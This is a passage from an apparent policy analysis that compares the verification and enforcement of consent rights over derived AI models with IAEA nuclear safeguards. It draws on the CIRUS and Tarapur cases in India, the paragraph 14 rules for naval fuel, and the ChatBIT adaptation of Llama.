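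Most models an inspectorate tests would probably not be derived from a declared model, so even an accurate test could produce many false accusations. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 models, of which 10 are true derivatives of a declared model. A test with a 90 percent detection rate finds 9 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990, it produces about 10 false alarms. A flagged model is then slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a true derivative.

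| Models tested | True derivatives | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 9 | 99.9 | 8% |

Answer-based tests have a serious problem when derivatives are rare. Nikolić and colleagues report that 90 to 95 percent of findings were correct, but their collections contained many derivatives, and the percentage would be lower if there were few.

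Weight tests produce far fewer false accusations, because the p-values for related pairs are so small. A threshold of one in a billion would still have caught all 69 related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Most of the remaining false accusations would involve models that are related for an innocent reason, such as a shared public ancestor. A sensible procedure would use models' answers to choose which ones to examine, then use their weights to decide whether they are related.

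### Comparison with environmental sampling

Environmental sampling is the IAEA's closest equivalent to these tests. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the particles they collect. If a plant has declared enrichment up to 5 percent uranium-235 and a particle contains 60 percent, the operator has to explain the discrepancy, even if the material itself is no longer at the plant.

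Inspectors cannot tell from a uranium particle alone how much material there was or who enriched it. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency found particles of highly enriched uranium at sites in Iran. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and the agency later judged that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for most of them. The measurements were correct, but they did not show that Iran had enriched the uranium. Similarly, a correct match between two models does not show that one was derived from the other.

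A test of a model's weights can identify its relatives more specifically than inspectors can usually identify the source of a particle of nuclear material, and any number of laboratories can repeat the test on identical copies of the file. But the test requires access to the model itself, while environmental sampling lets inspectors learn about material they never see, as long as they can enter the building.

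## Whether consent could be enforced after a model has been copied

Suppose inspectors prove that an army's model descends from weights that another state supplied on the condition that the supplier approve any further training. The supplier then needs a way to make the recipient stop. Suppliers of nuclear technology faced this problem twice in India, over the CIRUS research reactor and a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India never joined the NPT, so the suppliers could rely only on their own agreements and whatever pressure they could apply.

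### CIRUS and the meaning of "peaceful"

Canada agreed on 28 April 1956 to provide India with the reactor as aid. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the terms. Canada would pay the external costs of designing, building and installing the reactor. India would provide the site and local labour, and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The fuel could come from either country, so the agreement did not make Canada the only supplier.

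The United States sold India the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. The sales contract, dated 16 March 1960, limited the heavy water to research into and the use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes", and barred India from reselling it. The State Department (1970) quoted the contract in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi.

Neither promise expressly ruled out explosions, and some engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosives for civil work. In 1967 the United States set off a 29-kiloton device under New Mexico to release natural gas. By 1970 the US government held that nobody could distinguish the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive from that of a weapon. The State Department telegram *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (October 1970) warned that India might choose a different interpretation and leave the United States in a "very awkward situation".

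The United States gave India its interpretation in a formal note on 16 November 1970. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also told India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

Neither supplier had inspections strong enough to back up these warnings. The archive describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as weak. In a State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) told a colleague that Canada's nuclear regulator had thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and record it as scrap or processing losses.

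Schneider sent that cable on 18 May 1974, the day India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. India called the explosion peaceful and did not accept the American reading of its promise. A month later, US secretary of state Henry Kissinger admitted to his Canadian counterpart, Mitchell Sharp, that the American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy", according to the archive summary of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974). Sharp asked how they could stop the technology from spreading further, and Kissinger apparently had no answer.

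Canada immediately suspended nuclear cooperation. It also suspended other aid, except food, fertiliser and an agreement on debt, according to The Statesman. The two governments then tried to agree on better safeguards, but the talks failed, and Canada formally ended the nuclear relationship in May 1976 (Martin, *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*).

These penalties came after the explosion and hurt India less than they might have. The Soviet Union stepped in to supply reactor fuel and equipment. Western aid donors pledged India $1.4 billion in June 1974, $200 million more than the year before. The reactor stayed in India and ran until 2010.

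The United States was also reluctant to press its complaint. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) said the government had to raise the matter of the heavy water, since silence would undermine its 1970 warning. But it proposed waiting until the United States had finished seeking assurances about Tarapur, where it still had something to lose.

Canada had obtained better terms for a later power station in Rajasthan, where the IAEA applied safeguards under *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974). When India arranged to import Soviet heavy water in late 1976, it asked the IAEA whether they could simply amend that agreement to cover the new supply, according to an American cable in the Ford Library. The agreement therefore still existed months after Canada had formally ended nuclear cooperation. International inspections can continue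 after a supplier ends cooperation, as long as the inspection agreement does not end with the supplier's.

### Tarapur and the 30-year term

The United States reserved much stronger rights at Tarapur. Its agreement with India, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), came into force on 25 October 1963 and ran for 30 years. General Electric supplied two reactors, and the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium they needed. In return, India promised to run the station only on that uranium and on material produced from it.

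If India broke its guarantees and failed to correct this within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand the return of the equipment and the safeguarded nuclear material. It also had the first option to buy any plutonium that India did not need for its peaceful programme.

India could reprocess the used fuel in its own plants "upon a joint determination of the Parties" that safeguards could work there. This condition was narrower than the general veto that American law later required, because the two governments had to decide only whether safeguards would be effective. But the agreement had no procedure for when one government refused to make the determination, so the United States could block reprocessing by refusing.

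Two other terms later weakened the American position. India put on record that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because the station would run on American fuel, so it could argue that the reason for them would end if the fuel stopped. The IAEA took over the inspections in January 1971, but its mandate lasted only as long as the 1963 agreement. The IAEA Board's 1973 policy against such fixed-term arrangements came too late to prevent this one.

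The United States did stop supplying fuel to India. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities if they wanted American exports after September 1980, and India refused. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, defended the refusal in the lower house of parliament in April 1981 (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). He argued that a domestic law could not apply retroactively to an agreement with the force of a treaty, and said that some delivery delays had almost amounted to default.

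In June 1980, President Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and approved two more shipments of fuel to India. His deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, defended the decision to Congress, according to a newspaper account read out in the Lok Sabha. Christopher expected that if the United States refused the fuel, India would consider itself free of its 1963 obligations and might reprocess the fuel it already had. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

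By the time Rao spoke, only one of the two shipments had arrived. Earlier that month, American officials had told an Indian delegation that US law left little hope of more fuel, and had suggested that the two countries might end the agreement amicably. Ending it would have been a strange way to put pressure on India, because unless the parties had made other arrangements, the IAEA would also have lost its mandate to inspect the station.

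France replaced the United States as the fuel supplier. India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium* dates the change to 1977, but the United States was still delivering fuel in 1980, so the change must have come later. French supply kept the station running and left the 1963 agreement in place, which put off the legal dispute until the agreement expired.

### What survived in 1993

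The two governments had taken opposite positions by 1984. *Tarapur* (1984), a brief against India's claim by the Wisconsin Project, an American group, reports India's position that it was already entitled to extract the plutonium and, from 1993, to use it for any purpose, including weapons. The group argued that the United States could forbid extraction and that India would gain no right to make weapons in 1993.

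The timing mattered because used fuel has to cool before its plutonium can be conveniently separated. *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, a later article from the Wisconsin Project, followed a batch of uranium that would reach India by 1987 or 1988, leave the reactors by 1992 and finish cooling in about 1993. In India's view, the plutonium from this batch would be free of restrictions almost as soon as the fuel had cooled.

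As the date approached, a spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission said that expiry would automatically end international safeguards at Tarapur and free India to reprocess the spent fuel, which he said was Indian property. An American official replied that India would still need US consent to reprocess, which it did not have and was unlikely to get.

The agreement is limited to 30 years and has no clause extending inspection or the reprocessing condition past that date, so India seems to have had the better case on those two points. But India had promised to use whatever it received under the agreement "solely for peaceful purposes", and that promise has no time limit of its own, so the United States seems to have had the better case on weapons. No court or tribunal appears to have decided the question.

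India and the IAEA settled the inspection question themselves. They extended safeguards by exchanges of letters in October and December 1993, and a new agreement took effect on 1 March 1994. The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) follows the pattern the IAEA has used since 1974, so safeguards on the Tarapur material and anything derived from it have no fixed end date. The agreement also expressly forbids using the material in "any nuclear explosive device", which closes the loophole India had used at CIRUS.

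India had a practical reason to accept these terms. France had joined the NPT in 1992 and asked India to open all its nuclear plants to inspection, as Business India (1993) reported. India refused, so French fuel supplies ended when the contract expired in October 1993. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, said India would need a new deal to get fuel for the station.

The United States is not a party to the 1994 agreement, which does not give the supplier a veto over reprocessing. After the expiry, the United States neither removed the spent fuel nor conceded India's rights over it, according to India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo*.

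The United States and India settled the dispute in 2010 with an arrangement that lets India reprocess American-supplied fuel in dedicated plants. By then, such fuel had been accumulating at Tarapur for nearly 40 years, according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010).

### Which kinds of pressure worked

| Source of leverage | CIRUS | Tarapur |
|---|---|---|
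| Continued supply | Soviet supplies replaced Canadian ones | French fuel replaced American fuel, but the need for fuel after 1993 probably helped to preserve inspection |
| Physical custody | India held the reactor and its plutonium | India held the spent fuel |
| Inspection | Too weak to prevent the use of the plutonium | The IAEA inspected from 1971 and continued under a new agreement |
| Right of return | The reactor stayed in India | The United States had the right but did not recover the fuel |
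| Threat to end cooperation | Warnings did not prevent the test | Ending the agreement would have helped India's legal case |

India left most or all of the Tarapur plutonium in the spent fuel for decades, even though it held the fuel, owned it and claimed the right to reprocess it. Inspectors would have noticed if India had extracted the plutonium, and doing so would have put its future fuel supplies at risk. But leaving the plutonium in the fuel did little to hold back India's weapons programme, since India could make plutonium in CIRUS and other reactors outside safeguards. The consent requirement might have restrained India less if the Tarapur fuel had been its only source of plutonium.

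The United States had the most influence while India still expected more supplies. Once deliveries stopped, American officials had little left to withhold, and India could complain that the United States had broken the bargain first. India drew on this experience when it negotiated wider safeguards in 2008. In the draft that the IAEA published (2008), India made reliable access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" of its acceptance of safeguards and reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if supplies failed.

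A supplier's other interests also weaken its threats to cut off supplies. Christopher wanted to keep India's friendship, and in 2006 Congress exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements in the Atomic Energy Act, as Kerr and Nikitin note. A recipient that expects such treatment has less reason to fear losing its supplies.

### Taking back a model

The right of return would lose most of its value for models. The first fuel for Tarapur consisted of 598 fuel elements containing 82.9 tonnes of uranium, which the parties recorded to the nearest gram. If India had returned the elements, inspectors could have counted and weighed them, and India would no longer have had them.

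A recipient could return a model's weights, or erase every known copy in front of inspectors, and still keep another copy. Tying each copy to authorised machines, as Gomes proposes, would help only if the supplier had required it before delivery. Even then, the recipient could keep a student model it had trained on the original's answers.

A supplier could still withhold other things, and they differ in how quickly the recipient would feel the loss.

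Hosting a model on its own computers gives the supplier the fastest way to enforce consent, because it can close the recipient's account within minutes. A uranium supplier has no control that works as quickly, since a reactor holds enough fuel to keep running for months after deliveries stop.

A chip embargo would work slowly. Suppose a state owns 20,000 chips, loses a tenth of its remaining chips to faults each year and cannot buy replacements. After three years it would still have 14,580. The army in the opening example needs only 16 to train its copy, so an embargo would hurt the state's plans for new leading models long before it affected the army.

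Updates and later models are somewhere in between. A copied model keeps working without them, but the recipient falls behind rivals with newer models and misses security fixes. This gives an AI supplier a form of leverage that a uranium supplier lacks. It works best on a recipient that wants the leading model, while an army satisfied with what its copy can already do would lose very little.

Another supplier could undermine all of these threats, as the Soviet Union and France did in India. A recipient of an AI model might replace it with a public model the same day. Nuclear suppliers remedied this problem by agreeing on common conditions. In 1992 France insisted on much the same condition as the United States had in 1978, so India could no longer avoid the condition by turning from one to the other. AI suppliers would need a similar agreement, including on which models their companies publish.

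Another lesson from Tarapur is that an agreement should not make the recipient's duties on inspection and peaceful use depend on continued supply. Otherwise, the supplier cannot stop deliveries without weakening them. An AI agreement could provide that these duties continue even if the supplier cuts off chips or updates.

### Terms in AI supply agreements

Governments have begun to support AI exports in ways that resemble early nuclear cooperation, but their published terms deal mainly with hardware. When the United States and the UAE announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres.

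In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not mention models made with the chips. The detailed conditions are not public and may include terms on model weights.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers government support for complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Proposals must comply with existing export controls and policies on who may use the technology, but the order adds no consent right over fine-tuning, retransfer or derivatives. Existing export law covers little of this now that the 2025 rule on model weights has been withdrawn.

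These arrangements are closer to the CIRUS agreement than to the Tarapur agreement. The recipient makes general promises about use and diversion, but the public documents do not settle what happens to anything produced with the supplied items. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a government enforcing a consent right over a derivative model. The public enforcement cases, such as the American prosecution of a network that smuggled Nvidia chips, concern physical goods.

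Who operates the data centres may matter more than any of the written promises, because that determines who has custody of the weights.

### Who holds the weights

| Act that needs consent | Supplier holds the weights | Known recipient holds them | Anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Supplier can refuse to run it | Recipient can do it secretly | No supplier can prevent it |
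| Retransfer | Supplier decides who gets access | Supplier can punish transfers it discovers | Everyone already has access |
| Distillation | Supplier can limit and record queries | Recipient can do it secretly | No supplier can prevent it |
| Continued use | Supplier can end it | Supplier can only make it less attractive | No supplier can end it |

A consent right works well while the supplier holds the weights, because the recipient cannot fine-tune or transfer a model it does not have. The supplier's refusal takes effect immediately, without an inspector having to find a violation. The main exception is distillation. A customer who has already collected ten million answers can train a student model on them after losing access, so the supplier has to notice unusual queries as they arrive.

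Custody is less secure when the supplier's computers are in the recipient's country. If an American company runs a model in a data centre in the Gulf and the two governments fall out, the local government could send soldiers to seize the machines. The company could encrypt the weights and keep the keys in the United States, so that the weights on a seized machine would be unreadable once it shut down. But the weights have to be decrypted while the model is running, so skilled engineers might still copy them from a machine that was still on. Suppliers should probably keep their most dangerous models out of such data centres.

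After a transfer to a known recipient, the supplier is in roughly the same position as the United States at Tarapur, but is less able to check what the recipient does. Its consent right would matter most for acts that are hard to hide. A recipient that offered a derivative to paying customers, or passed it to a third government that used it openly, would risk losing access to later models. The supplier could also make small, harmless changes to each recipient's weights so that a leaked copy could be traced to that recipient, although merging or further training might weaken these marks.

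If a recipient secretly fine-tuned the model on its own machines, the consent right would give the supplier little more than a legal ground for complaint. A supplier that cannot accept this should refuse to hand over the weights, because it cannot refuse later. The right would still have some value if an intelligence service or a defector exposed the breach, since other suppliers could then join in withholding chips and models without having to argue about what the recipient had promised. When India used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor in a "peaceful" explosion, the United States had no agreed definition of peaceful use to rely on.

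Once anyone can download the weights, the supplier has no specific recipient to hold to a consent requirement. It also cannot threaten to withhold a later model from one user if it intends to publish that model too. Governments could still use ordinary domestic law to order websites to remove certain derivatives and to fine companies that sold them, but those laws would reach only people within their jurisdiction who used the model openly.

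## Whether the rule could reach military use

Nuclear rules differ in how far they restrict a state's armed forces. Using safeguarded uranium to power a navy submarine would break an item-specific agreement but could be legal under a comprehensive one.

Item-specific agreements are strict because of the IAEA's Statute. As INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 notes, the Statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance is not used "in such a way as to further any military purpose". A submarine reactor serves a military purpose even if the submarine carries no nuclear weapons. But the ban on military use applies only to the listed items and anything derived from them, so a state outside the NPT can still fuel a submarine with uranium that no agreement covers.

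Comprehensive agreements cover far more material but forbid less. They apply to peaceful nuclear activities, and inspectors check only that nobody diverts the material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The NPT doesn't forbid nuclear submarines, so the states that drafted INFCIRC/153 included paragraph 14, which lets material leave safeguards for such uses. Rauf, a former IAEA official and a critic of the paragraph, writes in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) that Italy and Germany were instrumental in getting it included.

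### How paragraph 14 works

A state that wants to use safeguarded material in a permitted military activity has to do the following, under the IAEA's text:

1. It tells the agency about the activity and makes clear that the use will not break any promise, backed by IAEA safeguards, to use the material only for peaceful purposes.
2. It also makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
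3. It agrees an arrangement with the agency that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
4. It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
5. It puts the material back under safeguards as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency must agree to the arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It cannot approve or reject the military activity itself or demand classified information about it.

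The first step protects suppliers because paragraph 14 doesn't release a state from a safeguarded promise of peaceful use that it made when buying uranium. Section 123a goes further by requiring American agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states to rule out any military purpose, so submarine fuel needs a separate agreement.

### Submarines for Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No country had concluded such an arrangement by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Three countries are negotiating one.

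Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United Kingdom and the United States. The three countries' agreement on naval propulsion took effect on 17 January 2025. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the agreement allows the United Kingdom and the United States to transfer nuclear material only once Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA. In June 2026 the mission reported in *Agenda item 11* (2026) that talks on the arrangement were continuing, including on how to account for the material and inspect the new facilities. It also reported that IAEA inspectors were already taking environmental samples in Australia.

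Brazil is building its own reactor and plans to run it on low-enriched fuel from its own plants. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina and a joint inspection agency, has a version of paragraph 14 that provides for "special procedures". Brazil proposed its procedures in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the counterproposal the IAEA made later that year. It also describes a method, which inspectors tested in September 2024, for checking the land-based prototype reactor without exposing secrets. In May 2026, Brazil told the NPT review conference that consultations had continued regularly since 2022, but it did not announce a finished arrangement (Brazil 2026).

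South Korea asked to begin talks in September 2026 and held its first technical consultation on 8 October. It plans to make the submarine fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China wants the Board and all member states to decide how the agency monitors this fuel, while the United States says the agency can negotiate directly with Seoul. The IAEA's head will send any finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it.

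Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine*, expects the three programmes to involve several thousand kilograms of weapons-grade and low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium. A tonne of uranium enriched to 93 percent contains 930 kg of uranium-235, or about 37 significant quantities, while a tonne enriched to just under 20 percent contains fewer than three.

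Rauf argues that suspending routine safeguards creates a gap in which inspectors lose track of the fuel. The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA will still be able to confirm that no fuel has been diverted. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (2026), in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, adds that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. This last point is a good answer to the charge that Australia is breaking the treaty, but it does not show that inspectors can close the gap.

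Suppose a navy loads 500 kg of uranium-235 into a submarine and returns used fuel containing 200 kg. The reactor should have consumed the other 300 kg, but checking this requires knowing how much energy it produced, which navies keep secret. If it consumed only 275 kg, then 25 kg is missing, which is what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". Sealed reactors that nobody can open at sea would make diversion much harder, and the AUKUS partners plan to supply complete, welded units. Until the IAEA publishes an arrangement, outsiders can't judge how well it deals with the remaining risk of diversion.

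### What the nuclear-weapon states offer

The five nuclear-weapon states do not need paragraph 14, because their safeguards agreements do not cover their military programmes. During the negotiations on the NPT, other governments complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare those of their competitors. The United States and the United Kingdom responded in 1967 by offering to open their civil plants to inspection as well, and the other three later made their own offers.

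Under these voluntary-offer agreements, the state gives the IAEA a list of facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. It usually picks only a few, since it would learn little from finding a diversion in a country that already has nuclear weapons. The United States leaves out facilities of direct significance to its national security. The five states can also withdraw material and facilities after notifying the agency.

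Britain and the United States must report transfers of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states, according to an IAEA statement reproduced in Security & Defence PLUS's *AUKUS Briefing Book* (2023). The United States would therefore have to tell the IAEA about submarine fuel it sent to Australia, but not about fuel it put into its own submarines.

The states with the most dangerous programmes therefore have the lightest duties. An AI agreement on the same pattern would inspect countries that fine-tune other countries' models and exempt the armed forces of the United States and China, whose companies train most of the leading models. If the agreement is meant to control the most capable models, the heaviest duties should fall on those two countries instead.

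Binding the United States and China would need a different bargain from the one that non-nuclear-weapon states accepted. Most of those states agreed not to acquire weapons they did not have, while the United States and China would be restricting military tools they already use. Each would probably do so only if the other did the same and could prove it. Arms control between rivals is a closer precedent than IAEA safeguards. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Both countries accepted these inspections because they were mutual and limited to agreed facts.

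### A military chatbot built on Llama

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese researchers had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In a paper that June, the researchers described fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 military dialogues. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to help process intelligence and support operational decisions.

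The training probably took very little compute. If each dialogue averaged 500 tokens, one pass through all of them would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, or 1/2,500 of the lowest reporting threshold in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The case became public because the researchers published a paper, not because anyone detected the training.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised. But it had published the weights and could not recall them. A Meta researcher doubted that so few dialogues could have added much, and there appears to be no public evidence that the PLA put ChatBIT into service.

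Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced it was making Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the offer to several allied governments. Meta's general ban on military use now applied only to some armies, which is roughly how supplier states treat nuclear technology.

The PLA has since needed Llama less. In October 2025, Reuters described a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek's permissive licence does not restrict military use. ChatBIT is therefore better evidence that armies can adapt public models cheaply than that China's army depends on American models. An agreement that exempted public weights would cover neither ChatBIT nor a military version of a DeepSeek model.

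### A ban on military derivatives

An AI agreement could copy the rule for IAEA assistance and forbid any military use of declared weights and their derivatives. Inspectors would not have to decide which military uses were acceptable. Finding a copy of a declared model in an army's intelligence unit would be enough to prove a violation.

The states that matter most would almost certainly refuse a ban on military use. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a ban would forbid work already under way. Its drafters would also have to specify whether an army hospital or payroll office counts as military, and India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion showed how a state can exploit a loosely worded promise. A government that objected to the definition could avoid the ban by training a military model from scratch.

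In the opening example, the army's copy would clearly be illegal. But the army already hides the copy, and a ban would only give it another reason to do so.

The ban makes more sense for weights that one state supplies to another. In nuclear practice, it applies to assistance, and the recipient accepts it to get that assistance. A supplier could require the recipient to accept the same ban before handing over a model, and the agreement could keep the ban in force even where it otherwise allowed military use, as paragraph 14 does.

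### Declaration without inspection

A second rule would allow military derivatives but require states to declare them. Nobody outside the armed forces would examine the models. Paragraph 14 covers most of what such a declaration would contain.

| What the state tells the IAEA | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| The use breaks no safeguarded promise of peaceful use | No supplier has forbidden military use of the parent model |
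| The material will not go into nuclear explosives | The model will not serve any purpose that the agreement bans |
| The period or circumstances without safeguards | The dates or circumstances in which the armed forces will use the model |
| The total quantity and composition of unsafeguarded material | The number of derivatives, their parents and their training compute |
| Any exports | Any copies sent abroad |

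Governments might accept this because it exposes little, and because non-nuclear-weapon states have accepted similar terms for submarine fuel. The army could legally fine-tune its copy to sort intercepted messages, but hiding the copy would violate the agreement.

A state could lie at almost no risk. Rauf's objection to paragraph 14 is stronger for AI models, because an army could return a model to civilian use and still keep a copy, whereas a navy has to return used fuel that inspectors can measure.

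Declarations could still be useful later if each one included a hash, a short number that a standard program calculates from a file. A hash does not reveal the model's weights, but changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash. Suppose the state declares four military derivatives, and a defector brings out a fifth. Inspectors could calculate its hash, find that it matches none of the four and then use weight tests to check whether it came from the declared model. Without hashes, the state could claim that the defector's file was one of the four. But the army could resave a declared model in a slightly different form and get a new hash, so a mismatch would justify an investigation but not prove cheating.

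### Coverage regardless of purpose

A third rule would cover every derivative of a declared model, civilian or military, but limit inspection to facts such as descent and training compute. Nobody would have to define military use, and an army could not escape the rule by relabelling its project. Inspectors could check a state's declarations, at least for the models it showed them.

To check whether its military model descends from the declared parent, the state could load both models onto a computer without a network connection. Both sides would examine the computer and the test program beforehand. The program would compare the models' weights, as in the test by Zhu and colleagues, and display only whether the models were related. The owner would then destroy the computer's storage. Inspectors would never see the weights, the training data or the model's answers.

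Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar system to measure plutonium from weapons while it stayed in a closed container. A light would show whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and exceeded an agreed mass, but the inspector would not see the measurements. The three built and demonstrated prototypes, but the two states never put the system into regular use.

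That history suggests that the main obstacle is trust in the computer. The owner would fear that it secretly recorded the weights, and the inspector would fear that the owner had rigged it to hide a match. Software makes both kinds of tampering easier to conceal. The rule would also reveal little about how dangerous a derivative is, because a fine-tune that translates weather reports and one that selects targets could have the same parent and training compute. Rivals would learn how many military derivatives a state had shown to inspectors and roughly how much training went into them, but not what they did.

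Compute records would be too coarse to reveal the army's fine-tuning run. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips working at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 10^25 operations a month. Fine-tuning the copy takes 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.06 percent of that, which could easily go unnoticed among interrupted jobs and rounding errors. The army could also use 16 undeclared chips.

Under this rule, too, inspectors would miss the army's copy until someone exposed it. They could then demand that the state submit the model for comparison, which they could not do if the agreement only required declarations. The state could refuse or present a different file. But a refusal would itself be a breach, and if a copy leaked, inspectors could run the comparison without the state's help.
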